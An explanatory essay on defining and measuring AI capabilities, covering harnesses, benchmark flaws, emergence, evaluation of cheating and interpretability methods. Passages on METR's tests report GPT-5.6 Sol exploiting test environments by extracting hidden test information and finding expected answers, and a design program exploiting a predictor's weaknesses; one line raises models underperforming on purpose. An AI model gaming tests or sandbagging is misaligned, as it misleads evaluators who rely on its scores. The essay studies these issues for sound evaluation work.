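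Separating attempts from successes helps to explain what fine-tuning does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fine-tune a model using people's preferences between its outputs. The trained model produces hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin think that it usually keeps the ability but tries less often, since a suitable prompt or a little more fine-tuning brings the behaviour back. Prompts can affect both attempts and successes. Showing the model a few worked examples helps it attempt the right task, while getting it to write out its reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

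### A model that never tries

Suppose fine-tuning worked so well that no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech. It would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and it would then have the ability under the conditional analysis.

Philosophers have known about this problem in humans for decades. Vetter and Jaster describe Betty, whose coma prevents her from having any thoughts but leaves intact the mechanisms that lead from one thought to another. If she tried to add 279 and 315 in her head, she would get 594. But in a good sense she still can't add them, because she can't begin. Vetter and Jaster conclude that abilities are probably not just a kind of disposition. A mechanism that would turn an input into an output is enough for a disposition, but someone with an ability must also be able to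 supply the input.

Unlike Betty, a language model normally relies on someone else to supply its input. It therefore seems reasonable to keep treating a model's capability as a disposition, as long as at least one available prompt triggers it.

Harding and Sharadin consider a similar amendment from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, under which a model can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X if it tried that action. They suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. Availability is then a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how small a probability is too small to matter.

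### Matching a function, or containing a circuit

Some researchers define capabilities without mentioning attempts. One approach specifies a target function g, such as addition, and a set of inputs A, such as all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. A model f has the capability over A if

f(x) ≈ g(x) for every x in A

This makes the claim precise and lets evaluators test it with statistics. If a model adds 300 randomly chosen pairs correctly, its error rate over the whole set is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. But a random sample will almost never include a sum like 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every digit. To claim that the model gets those sums right, evaluators need to test them separately or have some reason to think the model computes them the same way as other sums.

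*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a related definition, in which a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. This is stricter than the conditional analysis, which requires success under only one set of background conditions. The paper calls a capability "latent" if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs further training to acquire it.

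Another approach defines a capability by the presence of a circuit, a connected part of the network that carries out a particular computation. On this definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit that could add, even if that circuit is never active. Researchers look for circuits by altering a network's internal activity and observing the effects.

The three definitions agree about a model that adds correctly whenever someone asks it to, using a circuit for addition. They disagree about less straightforward models:

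| Model | Matches addition on the inputs | Would succeed if it tried | Contains a circuit that could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to do sums, but adds correctly if a prompt gets round the refusal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has memorised every sum of two two-digit numbers | Yes, for two-digit numbers | Yes, for two-digit numbers | Only if a table of answers counts |
| Has a circuit that adds, but no prompt makes the model use it | No | Not on the amended analysis | Yes |

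Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who has memorised every case has the ability, though memorising sums may look like cheating. They see memorising as a problem only when other cases remain. A model could memorise all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but the roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers are far too many for any network to memorise. A model that adds ten-digit numbers reliably must therefore have some general method, though it may not be the one people learn at school.

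The conditional analysis comes closest to what people normally mean by saying that a model can do something. Someone who wants to know how a product will behave in ordinary use may learn more from the function definition, because a model that always refuses to add is of little use as a calculator. The circuit definition is more useful to someone worried about which abilities a little fine-tuning could bring out. But if the rest of the network never uses the circuit's result, it is misleading to say that the model can already add.

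### What has the capability

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores. They treat everything else, including the procedure for picking tokens, as a background condition. They regard this division as largely a convention. If evaluators keep some feature the same in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. If developers surround the model with very complex software, it may be better to say they have made a new model.

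If a company adds a filter that blocks all of a model's harmful outputs, the combined system can no longer produce them, but the model still can, much as a fragile glass stays fragile when someone packs it well. Some writers are more interested in the combined system. For example, the main candidates for AI personhood in *Artificial Persons* (2026) are language models together with the software that gives them memory, planning and tools.

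Tools are a problem for the view that everything outside the core function is a background condition. Imagine a model that can't add twenty-digit numbers but can send them to a calculator and copy the result. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so they count as attempts to add. If the calculator is only a background condition, the analysis implies that the model alone can add twenty-digit numbers, which seems wrong. It is more accurate to say that the model can use a calculator and that the model and calculator together can add the numbers.

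The question matters for two scores that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. Software called a harness connects the model to the game and determines how much of its earlier work the model can access.

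According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These were the best scores with each harness, achieved at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the difference in settings does not explain the gap.

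OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. With the official harness, Sol had to work out the game again after every action.

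If the harness is a background condition, Astra's two scores do not conflict. The conditional analysis requires reliable success in only some conditions, so the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, and the 62.7% shows how much worse it performs without its earlier reasoning. If the harness is part of what has the capability, the scores belong to two different systems. The first description seems better here because context management, like memory, returns the model's earlier work to it but does not solve the games.

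ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run its own code. In one maze game, the model wrote programs to find routes and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is reasonable because the programs helped solve the game.

It is less clear which harness makes for a fair comparison between models. ARC Prize compares models using the Standard harness because it gives them all the same conditions. It also thinks a future AI with general, human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can hold back one model more than another, so evaluators should find the conditions in which each does best. OpenAI likewise recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, though it has an interest in the higher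 scores.

Either policy is defensible as long as every model in a comparison is scored under the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

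## Testing whether a model has a capability

Evaluators can learn about a capability, like any other disposition, only by putting the model in suitable conditions and watching what it does. An evaluation is therefore a kind of detection, and it can produce a false positive, where a model passes the test without having the capability, or a false negative, where it has the capability but fails.

As in physics, evaluators need to know the background, which here is the score that a model without the capability would get. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25 right, so a score of 27 is no evidence of knowledge. The background is usually harder to estimate, because a model can pass a test without the capability in ways other than guessing.

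### Passing without the capability

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of some kind, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the problems in a benchmark. Its score will be

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70

and the score alone doesn't show that ten percentage points of it come from memory.

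A model can also score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol do this on programming tasks. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Luck matters most when someone reports a single run. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A published success is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator also reports the failures.

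Finally, the program that marks the answers may be faulty. It can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, so it can cause both kinds of error.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark from 2023, with problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before anyone addressed the report, and then changes the code. The change has to pass hidden tests that check whether it solves the problem and breaks anything else.

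Some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it announced that this set had stopped being useful too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

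At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify.

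These flaws cause false negatives. If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that can do everything the descriptions ask but cannot guess the hidden requirements will score about 83.6%, which is not far above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem to see what they could recall. Each model could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem from the identification number alone. GPT-5 knew the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for such leaks.

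One case suggests that remembering a solution can improve a model's score, although being able to recall it doesn't prove that it did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software introduced it.

The false positives and false negatives do not cancel out. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass an unfair test that a model better at programming would fail, so the benchmark may rank models in the wrong order.

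The audit covered problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but not tests that accept bad solutions. Because of this selection, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Failing despite having the capability

Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that evaluators use to make a model show what it can do. Weak elicitation produces false negatives. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with small image generators whose training data they controlled completely.

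They trained the generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each with a numerical description. Then they asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To draw these, a model had to vary colour and size separately.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on copies of the models saved during training. They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by asking for a stronger blue, or altered the model's internal activity by adding the component that corresponded to blue. Each method worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. An evaluator who used ordinary prompts between 6,000 and 8,000 steps would have concluded that the model could not draw small blue circles.

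Neither method worked much before 6,000 steps, and both started to work at about the same point, which is evidence that they revealed the ability instead of giving it to the model. When the experimenters put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier copies, ordinary prompts also began to work at roughly that point. The model seems to have first learned to vary colour and size separately, and only later learned to do so in response to the prompt.

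In a more realistic test with photographs of celebrities, a model still could not produce women wearing hats on request after 2 million training steps, but it could when the experimenters altered its internal activity. Most of the evidence comes from simple synthetic pictures, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities.

Later results from large language models fit the hypothesis, although they concern finished models rather than stages of training. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games after OpenAI changed two settings. In February 2026, Epoch AI significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified, so a difference between scores from before and after that date may not be due to the models. A model might also do badly on purpose, which would make its failures even weaker evidence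 of what it can do.

Searching harder for a capability makes false positives more likely. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has about a 1.6% chance of getting 35 or more right. If evaluators try 50 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that the best score is 35 or more rises to about 56%. This is another case of the look-elsewhere effect, which evaluators can avoid by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

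### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A low score can also hide gradual progress, which is the main issue in the dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On many tasks, scores stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose steeply. For example, GPT-3 could do almost no three-digit arithmetic until it had about 13 billion parameters.

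One of their examples shows how easily people can misread a failure. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model with the same general design, later did well on the test.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is exactly right. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that such a test treats an answer with one wrong digit as just as bad as complete nonsense. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is

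accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily at each token, but its score rises from 11% to 90% because only perfect answers count. A weaker model that gets half the tokens right will produce a perfect answer only about once in a thousand questions, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test, although its true accuracy is not zero.

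Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the errors are not independent. If a model tended to get an entire answer right or wrong, the score would follow p much more closely. Their better evidence comes from rescoring the answers that four sizes of GPT-3 gave to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they counted how many changes would correct each answer, scores improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. When they asked more questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

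Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact matching could hide gradual progress. They thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is not a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold. With two options, a model's score goes from zero to full marks when the probability it gives the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some of these tests, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities instead.

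This reply works better for a single question than for a whole test. If the questions vary in difficulty, models will cross the thresholds at different sizes, and the average score will rise gradually. The score will jump only if models cross the thresholds for many questions at about the same size, which would itself need explaining. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large benchmark appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice scoring. That figure would be more informative if we knew what proportion of all the benchmark's tasks used those two methods.

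Later work has not settled the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research by Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predict their training text instead of by size. They found a tipping point that remained when they used continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures avoid the problem with thresholds, but a jump in vocabulary does not show that a model has suddenly become able to do a task.

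*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) discusses another explanation, that larger models are predictably better at using examples in the prompt and at following instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives changes to the scoring, the selection of questions and the prompt, and if there is evidence of a new mechanism inside the model. Scores alone can't provide evidence of a mechanism. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

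Any "mirage" is in how suddenly the ability appears, not in whether the model has it. A model that gets 90% of ten-token answers completely right can do the task, whether or not its score rose smoothly. Someone who needs whole answers to be correct should therefore use exact matching, while someone who wants to forecast the next model's abilities should also look at a score that gives partial credit.

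### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises a model's programming ability as a "time horizon". It gives the model tasks that take people different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep working.

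When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
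| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if evaluators discard those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, it is shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer otherwise.

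METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can produce false negatives, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success produces false positives if the claim is that the model can solve the task as set, but it may be reasonable if the claim is that the model can find security flaws.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis seems to favour discarding attempts in which the model cheated, since it was not trying to do the task as set. But discarding them will exaggerate the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. It also leaves few results. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

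METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the figures may depend on how METR phrased the instructions as well as how it scored the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

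METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This reasoning is sensible, but it would miss a result that breaks the trend. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark with fair tests and no contamination may still not measure what its name suggests. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the extent to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. With perfect tests, SWE-bench Verified would measure how often a model can resolve reported problems in 12 Python projects. It might still not measure "software engineering ability", because software engineers also work in other languages, decide what to build, and maintain software for years.

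Tests for people often rely on connections between skills. Someone who passes a difficult programming exam can usually write a simple program from a vague request, so the exam does not need to test this. Those connections may not hold for a language model. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) say that models' capabilities are hard to estimate partly because they may have a different "shape" from people's. They also say that targeted training confounds evaluation. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions, and the score may then rise more than the wider ability.

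The best check is to measure the capability in several ways, as Perrin did with Avogadro's number. If a model can repair software, it should succeed with unfamiliar projects and in other programming languages, and its success should not depend on irrelevant details such as function names. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence if the model could have seen all of them in training.

### Claims that a system has gained a capability

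Someone who claims that a system has gained a new capability is claiming that it can do something now and that it could not do it before. The first claim may be a false positive, and the second may rest on a false negative. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) gives a criterion for testing both claims and applies it to an AI system for designing RNA.

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit. It folds when units in different parts of the chain pair with each other. Given a target shape, the system has to find a sequence that folds into it. The difficult shapes contain pseudoknots, in which pairs cross. With the units numbered along the chain, a pair (i, j) crosses a pair (k, l) when i < k < j < l.

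The system had previously checked its designs with a program that cannot represent crossing pairs, so Chen and colleagues could prove without experiments that this program could never have confirmed a pseudoknot. They call this the exact part of the criterion, but it concerns only the checking program. The earlier system might still have produced a correct design that the program could not recognise.

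To test the claim that it can do this now, they began with a design program that used a predictor called pKiss to improve its sequences. According to pKiss, the program solved 43 of 60 pseudoknot targets. A second predictor, ProbKnot, confirmed only 2 of the 43, and only 1 passed all three predictors in the study, because the program had learned to exploit weaknesses in pKiss.

ProbKnot was not just unusually strict. An existing design program that does not use pKiss had solved the same 43 targets according to pKiss, and ProbKnot confirmed 26 of them. ProbKnot confirmed only the existing program's design for 25 targets, and only the new program's design for one. If the two programs were equally good, each of these 26 targets would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

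2 × (1 + 26)/2²⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

Chen and colleagues then built a program that had to satisfy both pKiss and ProbKnot, and kept the third predictor, ShapeKnots, out of the design process. They report the results separately instead of giving a single pass or fail:

| Question | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could the earlier checker have confirmed a pseudoknot? | No, by proof | It cannot represent crossing pairs |
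| Does the program do better than the earlier system? | Established | 1 to 9 of 60 targets, compared with 0 in all 24 runs |
| Does it do better than the program that exploited pKiss? | Established, narrowly | Higher success rate by 6.7 percentage points |
| Does it do better than an undirected search with the same allowance? | Not established | No difference in 300 paired trials |
| Does ShapeKnots confirm more of its designs than the exploiting program's? | Weak | Significant in one of three comparisons |
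| Did it manage without a ready-made design program? | Established | It never called one |

The comparison with undirected search is the most damaging because it suggests that the program succeeded by trying and repairing many sequences, not by directing its search. Chen and colleagues think a reliable search can still be a capability, but they conclude that their own program has not shown a robust new one.

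The researchers also looked for something that would do better, because a test that nothing can pass is not useful. They asked six AI models to write design programs and studied the two programs that ran without timeouts. In 951 paired cases, one of these programs and the researchers' own program both produced designs that satisfied the predictors pKiss and ProbKnot. In these cases, ShapeKnots confirmed 29.3% of the designs from the AI-written programs and 9.5% of those from the researchers' program. The AI-written programs also called the predictors far less often, so more computation does not explain their higher rate.

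These results show only how far computer models of RNA agree, because nobody made the molecules. The three predictors also share some assumptions about energy, so they can make the same mistakes. In a separate check, ShapeKnots recognised only about 11% of the natural pseudoknots.

The earlier system's score of zero is weaker evidence that it lacked the capability than it appears. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system had an objective other than making pseudoknots, which may be why it failed. The proof about the checker doesn't solve this problem, and most AI evaluations have no such proof. To show that a capability is new, evaluators would need to try as hard to elicit it from the old system as they did from the new one.

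## Intervening on the inside of a model

Testing a model's answers can show what it does, but seldom how it does it. To find that out, researchers examine the network itself, where they can read every number, change any of them and repeat the experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist being able to measure and move every atom at will. Even with that ability, the physicist might not understand a larger system such as the weather.

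A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. We can think of the list as a point h in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers don't know which patterns in these numbers matter. A feature is a part of the activations, or a direction in the space, that researchers take to stand for something, such as a topic or the colour of a game piece. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles because nobody sees either directly, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence.

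### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds a square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to add legal moves to lists of Othello moves. They gave it a separate symbol for each square but no information about the rules or which squares were adjacent. After training on 20 million random games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the figure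 rose only to 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe adds up the activations with a fixed set of weights, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

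| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from any activity that preserved the moves. The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, which suggests that its success on the trained network was mostly due to the network's training rather than the probe.

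A probe shows only that information is present. *Use and usability* (2026) calls this the least restrictive concept of representation, under which a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer, that layer might cause them, or something in an earlier layer might cause both the refusals and the activity the probe reads.

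Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read a different state for it, such as black instead of white. Each step was

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α is the size of the step. They had to repeat this in every later layer, because those layers also used unaltered activity from earlier moves and partly corrected the change. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the predictions changed to fit it, so the network was using something that the probe had read.

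### A better description of the same activity

Linear probes did poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation by probing for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours.

Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. A black disc is then +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe for "black" uses the same weights on every turn, so it cannot treat +1 as black on one turn and white on the next.

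Li and colleagues had therefore manipulated the representation while describing it in the wrong terms. The later work corrected the description, so discovery-that came before discovery-what. It also simplified the intervention, since the experimenters could now change the represented board by adding a direction to the network's activity. They found hints that the network might use more than one circuit to choose legal moves near the end of a game, so this representation may not fully explain those choices.

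Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy at linking the models' activity to the board without labelled examples, and the models had learned similar board features. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one network. The findings are evidence that the models contain information about the board, but showing that they use it would require interventions on each one.

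### Swapping and steering

Li and colleagues had to construct the altered activity, but researchers can also take it from another run of the same network. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as they expect.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. For 3 + 4 + 5, the intermediate sum is 7, and for 1 + 2 + 6 it is 3. The researcher finds the part of the network's activity that seems to hold this sum and copies it from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 12.

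A quantity like this may be spread over many activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a method that first transforms the space so that the quantity occupies only a few coordinates. If A is the transformation and D picks out those coordinates, the new activity is

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A h₁ + D A h₂]

where h₁ is the activity in the run being changed, h₂ is the activity in the other run, and I leaves every coordinate as it is. A computer searches for the A that makes the swaps have the predicted effects.

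This search can make it too easy for a swap to succeed. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues, who argue that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear transformation could match any algorithm to any network. We would then learn almost nothing from a successful swap about how the network works. Grant and colleagues consider only linear transformations, which are much less flexible.

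Steering does not require a second run. The researcher chooses a direction v and adds a multiple of it to the activity:

h' = h + αv

A larger α has a stronger effect, and a negative α suppresses whatever v stands for. One way to find v is to subtract the average activity on one kind of prompt from the average on another. Joshi and colleagues point out that making a model refuse requests by steering it shows that changing the activity there affects refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that steering will work on new kinds of prompt.

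### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Probes and steering work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for features without being given a list of them. It relies on the idea of superposition, which is that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The method has several steps:

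1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activity h at a chosen point.
2. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which says how active one feature is.
3. It tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions, ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training reduces |h − ĥ|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …). The first part penalises bad reconstructions. The second, whose weight is λ, encourages the autoencoder to leave most features at zero, which is what "sparse" means.
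5. Another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it. Researchers can score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text.

In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with autoencoders that had up to about 34 million features. They reported finding features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. When they set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum value, the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

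In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) distinguish the claim that autoencoders produce features people can interpret from the claim that people can use those features to steer models. A more ambitious claim is that features are units the model computes with. Anthropic's researchers looked for such units while Claude completed the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Features for Kobe Bryant, California and capitals were active, as one would expect if the model worked out the answer in steps. Ronge and colleagues object that the example shows only that the features were active together, not how they interacted.

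### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding, who later worked with Sharadin on the analysis of capabilities, proposed conditions in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property Z. Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise them as follows:

- **Information.** The activity carries enough information about Z for a probe to predict Z from it.
- **Use.** The model uses this information for its task, so removing it makes the model perform worse.
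- **Misrepresentation.** The activity can represent Z wrongly. If researchers insert the pattern for Z when Z is absent, the model should become more likely to behave as if Z were present.

Othello-GPT does well on these conditions. Probes recover the board, and when experimenters change a square in the internal board, the network outputs moves that suit the changed position, even though nobody has played it.

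*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects misrepresentation as a condition. Harding includes it because representing something correctly should help explain success, and representing it wrongly should help explain failure. The paper objects that neither explains anything by itself. An accurate map, for example, explains why a traveller arrived only if we also know where they wanted to go and how they used it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a case that favours Harding. If a network almost perfectly follows an algorithm for comparing inputs, but treats two different inputs as the same, it seems natural to explain its wrong answer by saying it misrepresented them.

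The misrepresentation condition makes a good experimental test, whether or not it belongs in a definition. Almost any damage to a network can make it perform worse, so a drop in performance is weak evidence that the removed activity was about Z. It is much harder to produce a specific mistake, such as a move that would be legal only if one disc were a different colour.

### A no-miracles argument for features

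Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for realism about features by using Putnam's no-miracles argument twice. First, they argue that well-trained networks make accurate predictions about data outside their training set, which would be a miracle if their internal structure did not at least roughly correspond to structure in the world. They conclude that such a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its representations.

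They then apply the argument to a researcher's account of the network. They argue that if the account correctly predicts the activity in each layer, and the activity meets Harding's conditions when researchers intervene on it, it would be another miracle for the account not to roughly match what the network was doing. The match has to hold at each stage because different methods can give the same output. For example, two people can both work out that 12 × 15 is 180, one by long multiplication and the other by adding 120 and 60.

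The network's success does not establish that features are real units. It gives us reason to think the network has captured something about the world, but this may be spread over the network's activity in a way that does not divide into separate parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of unreliable shortcuts.

The argument from the researcher's success is better because it requires evidence about the parts, but few accounts meet its standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic, the kind people use with clocks, may meet it. They say that the model's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute some other explanations for part of its computation. Van Fraassen's reply to Putnam also applies here, because a collection of published successes is not very surprising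 if researchers mostly publish the accounts that worked.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Claude is not public, so Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1, a publicly available model with 8 billion parameters. They assumed that similar models learn similar features. They used ready-made autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with 32,768 features, and feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

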